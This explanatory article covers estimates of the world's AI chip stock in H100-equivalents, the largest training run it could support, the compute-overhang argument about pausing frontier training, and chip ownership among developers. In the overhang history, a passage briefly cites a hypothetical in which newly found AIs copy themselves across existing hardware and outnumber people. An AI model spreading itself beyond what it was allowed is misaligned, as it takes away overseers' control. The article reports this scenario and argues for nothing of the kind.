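# The world's stock of AI chips and the largest training run it could support

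## What is being measured, and why does it matter for a pause?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. Companies install them by the thousands in data centers to train new AI models and run finished ones. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. The total has grown a great deal since.

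The size of this stock affects what can be built next by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also matters for proposals to pause frontier training, because factories might keep making chips during the pause, and the first model trained afterwards could then be a much bigger advance than earlier models were. We can assess this concern partly by calculation, using a few units.

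### What the chips do

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input by multiplying and adding. Most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, together. The entries of the result do not depend on each other, so an AI chip can compute many of them at once using thousands of small arithmetic units, far more than an ordinary processor has.

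One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2022, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it performs. At equal efficiency, a thousand chips working for a hundred days do as much arithmetic as ten thousand working for ten days.

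Developers use their chips mainly for training, experiments and inference. In training, the model processes text, images or tasks, and the developer measures how far its output falls short, adjusts its parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times to produce a finished model. Before the final training run, researchers do many smaller runs, called experiments, to test data and methods, and they discard most of the resulting models. Inference means running a finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer users. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but inference continues as long as the model has customers. Figures quoted for the size of a model's training usually cover the final run but not the experiments.

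Training and inference have become somewhat harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on how well they scored, so a good part of training consists of generating text. The same chips can often do all three jobs. A developer can move chips from serving users to a training run, but this slows the service or reduces revenue. The number of chips in the world therefore doesn't determine how many are available for training.

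### A common unit for unlike chips

Chip counts can mislead because some chips are much more powerful than others. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025, Amazon took delivery of about 575,000 of its Trainium2 chips and Nvidia sold about 541,000 of its B300s. Although there were fewer Nvidia chips, they had three and a half times the total computing power.

Researchers get around this by measuring chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of deliveries, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak speed on dense 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100. "8-bit" means that each number is stored in eight binary digits. "Dense" excludes the higher speeds that some makers advertise for matrices with many zeros. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and the 8-bit format because the major laboratories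 now use it widely for inference and training.

The B300, a mid-2025 upgrade of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, shows how the conversion goes. Its peak is about 5,000 trillion operations per second:

- 5,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.53 H100e per chip
- 541,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100e

The first line comes from a specification sheet and is quite reliable. The number of chips is less certain, because Nvidia publishes its revenue by quarter and Epoch AI has to infer the number of units from estimated prices. Its 90% interval for that quarter is 461,000 to 638,000 chips, or 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e.

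The same database gives these rates for some other chips:

| Chip | Maker | H100e per chip | Chips that equal 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (a slower version for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 | 6.7 million |
| A100 (the generation before the H100) | Nvidia | 0.32 | 3.2 million |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 1.5 million |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 1.3 million |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 | 430,000 |
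| B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 400,000 |

A known weakness of the unit is that it compares chips only by their rated arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e because its arithmetic is no faster than the H100's, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which makes it better for many jobs. The links between chips and the quality of the software also affect what a chip gets done, but the ratio leaves them out too. Comparing chips at 16 bits instead of 8 would give much the same result, because on most chips halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed.

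### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run turns into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory and results from other chips, and because now and then a chip breaks and the run has to go back to its last saved state.

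Developers normally report utilization as a share of the peak for the number format they trained in. The 16-bit peak is half the 8-bit peak, so a developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic and reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak has reached only about 20% of the 8-bit peak. Calculations with H100e need utilization relative to the 8-bit peak, so multiplying H100e by the reported 40% would give a run twice its true size. A reasonable round value for utilization of the 8-bit peak is 30%, within a range of perhaps 20% to 40%.

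Take 10,000 H100s that train for 90 days.

- Combined peak speed: 10,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 = 1.98 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Time: 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.78 million seconds
- Work at full peak speed: 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP
- Work at 30% utilization: 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At 20% utilization the result is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 40% it is 6.2 × 10^25. Uncertainty about utilization therefore changes the answer by a factor of two, even without any uncertainty about the number of chips. In the middle case, each H100e provides 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days, and multiplying this by any number of H100e gives the size of the training run they could support in that time.

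Because the terms multiply, doubling the number of chips has the same effect as doubling the time if utilization stays the same. But utilization tends to fall as the number of chips rises, because more chips have to exchange more data and failures are more frequent. The formula is correct for any given utilization, but it can't predict the utilization of a cluster of a size that nobody has built yet.

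### Sold, running, available, usable

At the same rate, the B300s above (1.37 million H100e) would perform about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP if they all worked together for 90 days. That is 137 times the run on 10,000 H100s, using only one quarter's sales of one product. No developer could have carried out that run, though, and explaining why requires distinguishing four quantities that people often confuse.

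Sales are the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its vendor books the revenue, on delivery to the immediate customer. Epoch AI points out in its notes on chip ownership that this customer may be a firm that assembles servers and has yet to ship them. The count leaves out vendors' unsold inventory and still includes chips that owners have retired, though the retired chips matter little while new chips so heavily outnumber old ones.

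Fewer chips are running than have been sold. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery, and it needs buildings and electricity. Each B300 can draw 1,400 watts, so 541,000 of them can draw about 760 megawatts, and the data centers around them need roughly twice that. The delay matters more when the stock is growing fast. A three-month delay would leave the chips sold in the latest three months switched off. Those chips make up about a fifth of all chips ever sold if the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, and about a quarter if it grows 3.3-fold, the yearly average that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2022.

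Another measure is how many chips one company can use, and ownership is a poor guide to this. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's. Google owns many chips but divides them among Google DeepMind, its other products and outside customers. Epoch AI therefore keeps separate estimates, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), of the computing power that the leading developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips.

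The number of chips that one run can use is the smallest of all. A developer with a million H100e needs some of them to serve users and run experiments. Its chips may also be of several kinds and spread across sites hundreds of kilometers apart, with links too slow for the data exchange that training requires. Some of these limits are choices that a company or government could relax if it badly wanted one enormous run, but others are physical, or at least take years of construction to remove. An estimate of the largest possible run depends heavily on which limits one treats as fixed.

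### The overhang worry

Suppose that governments or companies agree to stop frontier training for two years, but the agreement does not cover chip production. Factories keep making chips and data centers keep installing them, mostly to serve users of existing models. When the pause ends, a developer has access to several times as many chips as it had for its last run, and may also have two years of better methods that it has never tried at full scale. Without the pause, developers would have used the extra computing power to train a series of models, each somewhat larger than the last, and people would have had time to study each one. After the pause, all of it could go into the next model. Computing power that exists but has not yet been used for frontier training is called compute overhang.

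The idea predates today's AI and began as a point about software. In a 2010 conference talk, summarized in Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman responded to a common forecast that cheap hardware as powerful as a human brain would lead to human-level AI within decades, and then to explosive growth in intelligence. They asked what would happen if software were the harder part. Hardware would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the right program, so the later they found it, the more hardware there would be to run it on. If human-level AI arrived early, the growth that followed would therefore probably be slower and more predictable than if it arrived late.

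Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described the same situation in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) and called it "computing overhang". Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it again in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), imagining that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. Once someone finds them, the new AIs could copy themselves across the existing hardware, soon outnumber people, and perhaps think thousands or millions of times faster.

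According to *Superintelligence 27*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that faster hardware progress probably means a larger overhang and so a faster intelligence explosion, with less time to respond and a better chance for small, less careful projects. An earlier summary in the series, *Superintelligence 6*, describes the mechanism closest to today's worry, which is that a project might grow by orders of magnitude simply by buying more hardware.

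These writers were mostly thinking about running AI systems. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a short reference entry, still defines the term that way, as a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does. In the pause version, the software exists but a rule holds developers back. They would first use the accumulated chips to train a larger model, but could then use the same chips to run a great many copies of it, so the older concern remains.

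The newer version has become an argument against pausing. The reasoning is that as long as the most capable AIs always use a large share of the world's computing power, no backlog of unused hardware can build up and change stays gradual. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents this argument and rejects it.

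The phrase "compute overhang" now has so many meanings that one forum post is titled *Taboo “compute overhang”*. A commenter on that post used it to mean the gap between the intelligence people get from the computing power behind the first human-level AI and the intelligence that AI could get from the same machines after improving its own software. Nobody can measure that gap today. Headroom is easier to measure. It is the size of the largest training run the available chips could support divided by the size of the largest run anyone has carried out, both measured in FLOP.

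## How are the world's AI chips counted?

No public register of AI chips exists, and most makers don't publish how many they sell. They do publish revenue, and reporters and analysts find out a good deal about prices. Epoch AI's estimates start from these figures. Another approach is to look for the data centers that house the chips and the electricity they use. This finds chips that are running, which revenue can't show, but only at sites someone has spotted, while revenue covers nearly the whole market.

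### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so its chips matter most for the total. They are also the easiest to count. Each quarter Nvidia reports what its data center division earned from "compute", meaning GPUs and some of the server equipment around them, separately from networking. This revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI divides it among chip models with the help of remarks that Nvidia makes to investors, for example that the Blackwell generation brought in nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. The rest is a division:

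$$\text{chips of one model} = \frac{\text{compute revenue} \times \text{that model's share}}{\text{average price}}$$

Epoch AI's figures for the B300 in the third quarter of 2025 imply sales of about $23.3 billion, at about $43,000 per chip. Epoch AI gives a price range of $38,000 to $49,000.

- At $43,000: 541,000 chips
- At $49,000: 475,000 chips
- At $38,000: 612,000 chips

The main source of uncertainty is the price per chip, because large customers negotiate discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue pays for other components. Epoch AI accounts for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from within its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. For the B300s above,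 the interval is 461,000 to 638,000, only a little wider than the range that price alone produces.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that can be used to test the method. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) through October, not counting China, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He counted the two halves of each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. In H100e, Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million and the model's to 10.7 million, a difference of 7%.

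The Hopper comparison is a weaker test than it looks. When Epoch AI fixed a bug in its code in January 2026, the corrected model gave a higher Hopper count than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its assumed prices slightly to bring the count down. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better sign of how far off the method can be.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that does the detailed design and arranges production. Google doesn't publish the numbers, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's accounts. For 2024 the steps were:

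- Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips and AI networking equipment.
- Custom AI chips brought in roughly two-thirds of this, or $8 to $8.5 billion.
- Meta, the other large customer, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for TPUs.

Epoch AI then estimates the price by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays roughly $12,000 for it at a gross margin of around 60%.

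The result also depends on which TPU generations the money bought, and the evidence for that comes largely from conversations with experts. At the prices Epoch AI uses, $1 billion buys about 230,000 H100e of TPU v6e chips but only 77,000 H100e of v5p chips, which have more memory and are better suited to training. When Epoch AI revised its estimate of the mix in January 2026, its estimate of Google's computing power rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

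TPU sales have since grown a great deal. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts TPU shipments in that quarter at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. Broadcom also began shipping OpenAI's first chip that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. This makes Google's share of the revenue harder to isolate, because analysts must subtract sales to another customer.

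The largest known error was in the estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI first thought that two Amazon campuses held about a million of them at the end of 2025, and guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips these were to reach a total of 2.5 million. It noted in its database that it was relatively confident the number was above 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate accordingly. In January it had estimated 575,000 Trainium2 chips for the third quarter of 2025 alone, but it now estimates about 650,000 for the whole second half of that year.

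In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley had forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for the year, based on the packaging capacity reserved for them at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. That earlier forecast matches Epoch AI's revised figure of about 1.1 million for 2025. The error in Epoch AI's original estimate added roughly 0.7 million H100e to the world total, less than 4% of the stock at the end of 2025.

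Epoch AI relies on other analysts for its Huawei estimate, and they disagree. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 Ascend 910C chips for 2025, the brokerage Bernstein projected 350,000, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds. Epoch AI mainly followed SemiAnalysis, whose work was the most detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100e for the year, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000, which is below that interval. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its Huawei ranges too literally. Even if the Huawei estimate were off by half, the total for world sales in 2025 would change by only about 2%.

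### Why most ranges span a factor of two

Epoch AI says most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the middle estimate. A few moderate uncertainties can produce a range this wide. Suppose a chip's share of revenue could be off by 20%, the maker's margin could shift the price by 25%, and the production cost could shift it by 30%. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.5 either way.

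Some estimates are much less certain than others. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the top of the interval is 1.4 times the bottom. For the TPU v7, which was just entering production, the interval runs from 24,000 to 78,000 chips, a factor of more than three.

The world total should be more accurate than the estimates for most individual makers, because Nvidia's chips, the best documented, make up about two-thirds of it and errors for different makers partly cancel. In a bad case, the Nvidia estimate might be wrong by 10% and all the others by 50% in the same direction, which would make the total wrong by about a quarter. For a central estimate of 20 million H100e, that gives a cautious range of 15 to 25 million.

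### Checks from buildings and electricity

Large data centers are hard to hide because they take a year or more to build, need permits, and are visible from space. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Analysts use satellite images and permits to judge which buildings are finished and how much electrical power they can draw, then convert that figure into H100e based on the chips inside. The 80% interval for a single site's estimate extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

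The census is most useful for setting a minimum for the world total. If the total were half of what the sales data implies, those 86 sites would hold almost nine-tenths of it. That would leave very little for everyone else, although Epoch AI's separate database lists more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers. The census is much less useful for showing that the estimate from sales data is too low, because the missing chips could be at sites that nobody has examined. Amazon's case shows that extrapolating from known sites is risky. The estimate for its two campuses was compatible with the company's later disclosure, but the guess about their share of the total was wrong.

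Electricity use provides another check on the chip count. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A chip in Nvidia's GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much arithmetic, so it uses about 830 watts per H100e. The average for the mix of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 was about 1,060 watts per H100e. Cooling and other building loads add at least 10% and sometimes far more, so the whole facility needs roughly 1,200 watts or more per H100e.

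OpenAI is a good test case because it has disclosed its power capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). A separate calculation, which divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud computing spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices, gives 1.64 million H100e. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000 H100e, but their ranges overlap.

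This supports the conversion from power to chips, but covers only one company. By the same conversion, the world's 20 million H100e would need about 21 gigawatts for computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts total AI data center capacity at "roughly tens of gigawatts" by late 2025. The two figures are compatible, but that range is so wide that the comparison can only rule out large errors.

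### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's first release gave a total of over 15 million H100e. It came out on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, but most of its data ended in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter article from May, estimated that chips totaling about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. The makers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by then, so the average chip was equivalent to about one H100.

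Totals for earlier dates can be calculated by adding up the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's January table and subtracting the later reduction in the Trainium2 estimate. The totals are 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024, 12.2 million in mid-2025 and 16 million at the end of September 2025.

For mid-2026, one can start from the growth rate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that computing power itself grew 2.6-fold over the same year, to mid-2026:

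- 12.2 million × 2.6 ≈ 32 million H100e

One can also start from the 20 million at the end of 2025. Sales in the last quarter of that year were about 4 million H100e, and growth of 2.5-fold a year means 26% a quarter:

- First quarter of 2026: 4 million × 1.26 ≈ 5.0 million
- Second quarter of 2026: 5.0 million × 1.26 ≈ 6.3 million
- Total by mid-2026: 20 + 5.0 + 6.3 ≈ 31 million H100e

Both methods use Epoch AI's data, so they can't reveal errors in it, but they show that its totals and growth rates are consistent. A reasonable figure for mid-2026 is 31 million, with a cautious range of 23 to 39 million.

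One published figure suggests a much larger total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, summarized Epoch AI's site census as of July 2026. It described more than 60 sites that together had about 12 million H100e, "roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute". Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives a world total of about 44 million H100e.

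The two numbers most likely measure different things. The 27% refers to deployed computing power, but some of the article's 60 sites were still under construction, so the 12 million may include capacity that wasn't running yet. 27% of a sold stock of 31 million H100e would be about 8 million, and the other 4 million of the 12 million would be unfinished. A true total of 44 million in July would also require sales of about 12 million H100e a quarter in the first half of 2026, three times the rate at the end of 2025. At the recent pace, the sold stock would reach 44 million only around November 2026 and would be near 50 million at the end of the year.

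### How many of them are running

Nobody publishes a count of chips that have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI assumes a delay between sale and first use, so it treats the stock running today as equal to the total sold up to some months ago. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. The full delay can be longer when the chips go first to a firm that assembles servers. Epoch AI's model for OpenAI uses a delay of 1.5 to 6 months, most likely about 3.

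| Date | Sold stock (million H100e) | Running, with a delay of one quarter | Running, with a delay of two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Mid-2025 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Mid-2026 | 31 | 25 | 20 |

At the end of 2025, buyers had paid for between 4 and 8 million H100e that were not yet in use, more than the world had bought in total by the end of 2023.

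The true delay could be shorter or longer than the table assumes. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Owners therefore have a strong reason to run every chip they can. Many chips could still be in storage, however, because a shortage of power or finished buildings would keep them there and raise rents for the chips already running. If the delay is long, owners could keep installing stored chips during a pause even if factories stopped making new ones.

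### Worn-out chips and missing makers

Epoch AI's count includes broken and retired chips, but they make little difference so far. About half of the computing power sold by mid-2026 was sold in the preceding nine months. Everything sold before 2024 comes to about 1.6 million H100e, so removing all of it would lower the mid-2026 total by only about 5%.

Failures among newer chips could matter a little more. At recent growth rates the average unit of computing power is about a year old, so if 5% of chips failed for good each year, the stock would be about 5% smaller than the sales data implies. The correction would be larger if growth slowed and the average age rose.

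Developers also stop using chips for frontier training before the chips wear out. For leading designs since Nvidia's 2017 V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Owners can still use these older chips for other work.

The database also leaves out several makers, which makes its total too low. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has its own Maia chips. Intel missed a $500 million sales target for its Gaudi chips in 2024, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq sell chips for fast inference. Epoch AI thinks the missing makers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Its research on each company was fairly shallow, but a large maker would be hard to overlook because it would need scarce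 memory and packaging capacity.

The count also excludes gaming GPUs, which are poorly suited to large training runs. Smuggling moves chips between countries but doesn't change the world total. Leaving out some chipmakers makes the total too low, and not subtracting failed chips makes it too high. Each error is perhaps 5% to 10%, so they roughly offset each other and the 31 million figure doesn't need adjusting.

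### Growth of sales and growth of the stock

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Its earlier estimate of the same trend, which went back to 2022, was 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). The lower rate is a better guide to the present because the earlier estimate includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT.

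Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. A lull between chip generations could also explain the apparent slowdown, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter. The trend in spending suggests similar or slightly slower growth. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been rising by about 70% a year, and a dollar has historically bought about 30% more AI computing power each year, which together give growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

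Both of Epoch AI's rates describe sales. The stock is the sum of all past sales, and its growth over a year depends on how large the year's sales are compared with what was already there:

$$\text{growth of the stock} = 1 + \frac{\text{sales during the year}}{\text{stock at the start of the year}}$$

Sales of about 13 million H100e in 2025, 2.7 times those of 2024, tripled the stock from 6.7 million to about 20 million. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate. If they instead held at 4 million H100e a quarter from the end of 2025, the stock would still rise to 36 million after one year and 52 million after two. It would stop growing only if sales fell to the rate at which chips are retired, which is now close to zero.

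### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100e measures only peak arithmetic. Epoch AI points out that this makes it a fairly good guide to a chip's value for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It is a worse guide for inference. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, so their speed depends heavily on how fast the memory can deliver data. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the speed of the links between chips also matters. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72 with very fast links, which the H100e doesn't measure.

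Comparing chips at 8 bits also understates the difference between Blackwell chips and the H100. Developers now use 4-bit formats for some work, and Blackwell chips can calculate directly in 4 bits, while the H100 can't.

Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index to account for memory and communication between chips. Using this index, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The 8-bit computing power of the same chips grew 2.6-fold over that year, so the capacity to run agents per H100e rose about 1.8-fold.

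The H100e therefore understates growth in the number of AI systems the world could run at once. It remains the right unit for the size of a training run in FLOP, because it counts the same operations. Reinforcement learning falls between these two cases because it involves so much text generation. Chips with better memory and links can reach higher utilization, and get through more training, than their H100e rating suggests.

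## Who owns the chips, and who gets to use them?

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's stock of sold AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But owning chips is largely a separate business from training frontier models, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

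| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of the sold stock |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 | about 11% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 | about 35% |
| Chinese companies | 1.0 | just over 5% |
| Everyone else, including smaller cloud companies | 4.8 | about 24% |

The third and fifth rows are what remains after subtracting the other rows from a total of 20 million. Epoch AI uses "ownership" loosely to mean control of the chips. Outside investors own part of some data centers, and some companies have borrowed against theirs.

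Much of the hyperscalers' gain came from chips they design themselves. Google's TPUs rose from about 14% of the world's stock at the end of 2024 to 19% a year later. The hyperscalers' true gain since early 2024 was probably a little smaller than eight points, because the data leaves out TPUs from before 2023, and including them would raise the starting share of 63%.

### How analysts assign chips to owners

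Custom chips are easy to assign to owners. Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google, every Trainium to Amazon and every Huawei Ascend to Chinese companies. This rule will become less accurate because Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Nvidia's chips are harder because it has many customers and doesn't publish what each one buys. It does tell investors roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from the largest. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the five hyperscalers accounted for slightly more than half. To divide this among them, Epoch AI starts from two outside estimates:

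- Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google, in figures that run to January 2025.
- The research firm Omdia counted chips. It estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

Epoch AI averages the two figures and converts the results from shares of Nvidia's total revenue to shares of its data center revenue, which made up about 88% of the total. Meta's average of 9.5% becomes about 11%.

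Epoch AI then compared these shares with the companies' spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Meta would have put a smaller part of its capital spending into Nvidia's chips than in 2024, which is implausible because AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta, and reported that the vast majority went on computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates Oracle's share at 7% to 8%.

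The hyperscalers' combined share is fairly reliable, because Nvidia's own statements establish it to within a few percentage points. The split between them is much less certain. In January 2024, for instance, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, about 50% more than Omdia later estimated it had bought.

### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used for all purposes. Epoch AI chose these five because it believes they had more computing power than any others. In these estimates, chips that Google rents to Anthropic count as Anthropic's.

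| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range, end of 2025 | Main source of chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
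| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |
| Total | 1.46 | 6.13 | | |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips stand in its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers near Memphis. Google DeepMind has the widest. Epoch AI reaches its figure in three steps:

- Google owned about 4.98 million H100e.
- About 69% of them were running: 3.42 million.
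- Google DeepMind used about 46% of those: 1.58 million.

The estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's computing power, 46%, involves a lot of guesswork. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's computing power for machine learning goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use about 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and about 57% of the other half. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's total. If so, adding inference could easily bring DeepMind's share above half. Epoch AI uses the same method for Meta's laboratory and estimates its share at about 52%.

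In a memo to investors, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Amazon's data centers offer a partial check. Two campuses probably provided Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of more than a million H100e is plausible. Reported spending fits less well, because Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, while 1.4 gigawatts is about 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, and it probably paid less for each one, which could explain the difference.

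### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its power capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so its chips should be roughly the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. By the end of 2025 that meant about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation goes as follows:

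- Power for 1.48 Hopper chips, with their servers and networking: 1.48 × 1,453 watts ≈ 2,150 watts
- Power for one Blackwell chip: 2,090 watts
- Computing power of this group: 1.48 × 1.00 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e
- Computing power per megawatt: 4.01 H100e ÷ 4,240 watts ≈ 945 H100e
- Total: 1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.80 million H100e

This corresponds to about 1.1 million physical chips. The full model gives a slightly lower estimate of 1.74 million H100e, partly because it includes some older A100s, which do much less arithmetic per watt.

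The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks the figure most likely covers the computing equipment alone. If it also covers cooling and other building loads, the equipment gets only 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts, and the simplified calculation gives 1.06 to 1.63 million H100e. Epoch AI puts the chance of this broader meaning at 10%, partly because the low end looks too small for what OpenAI spent on cloud computing that year.

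Also, if chips take longer to install, fewer of OpenAI's chips would have been Blackwells by December, so the same power would have supported less computation.

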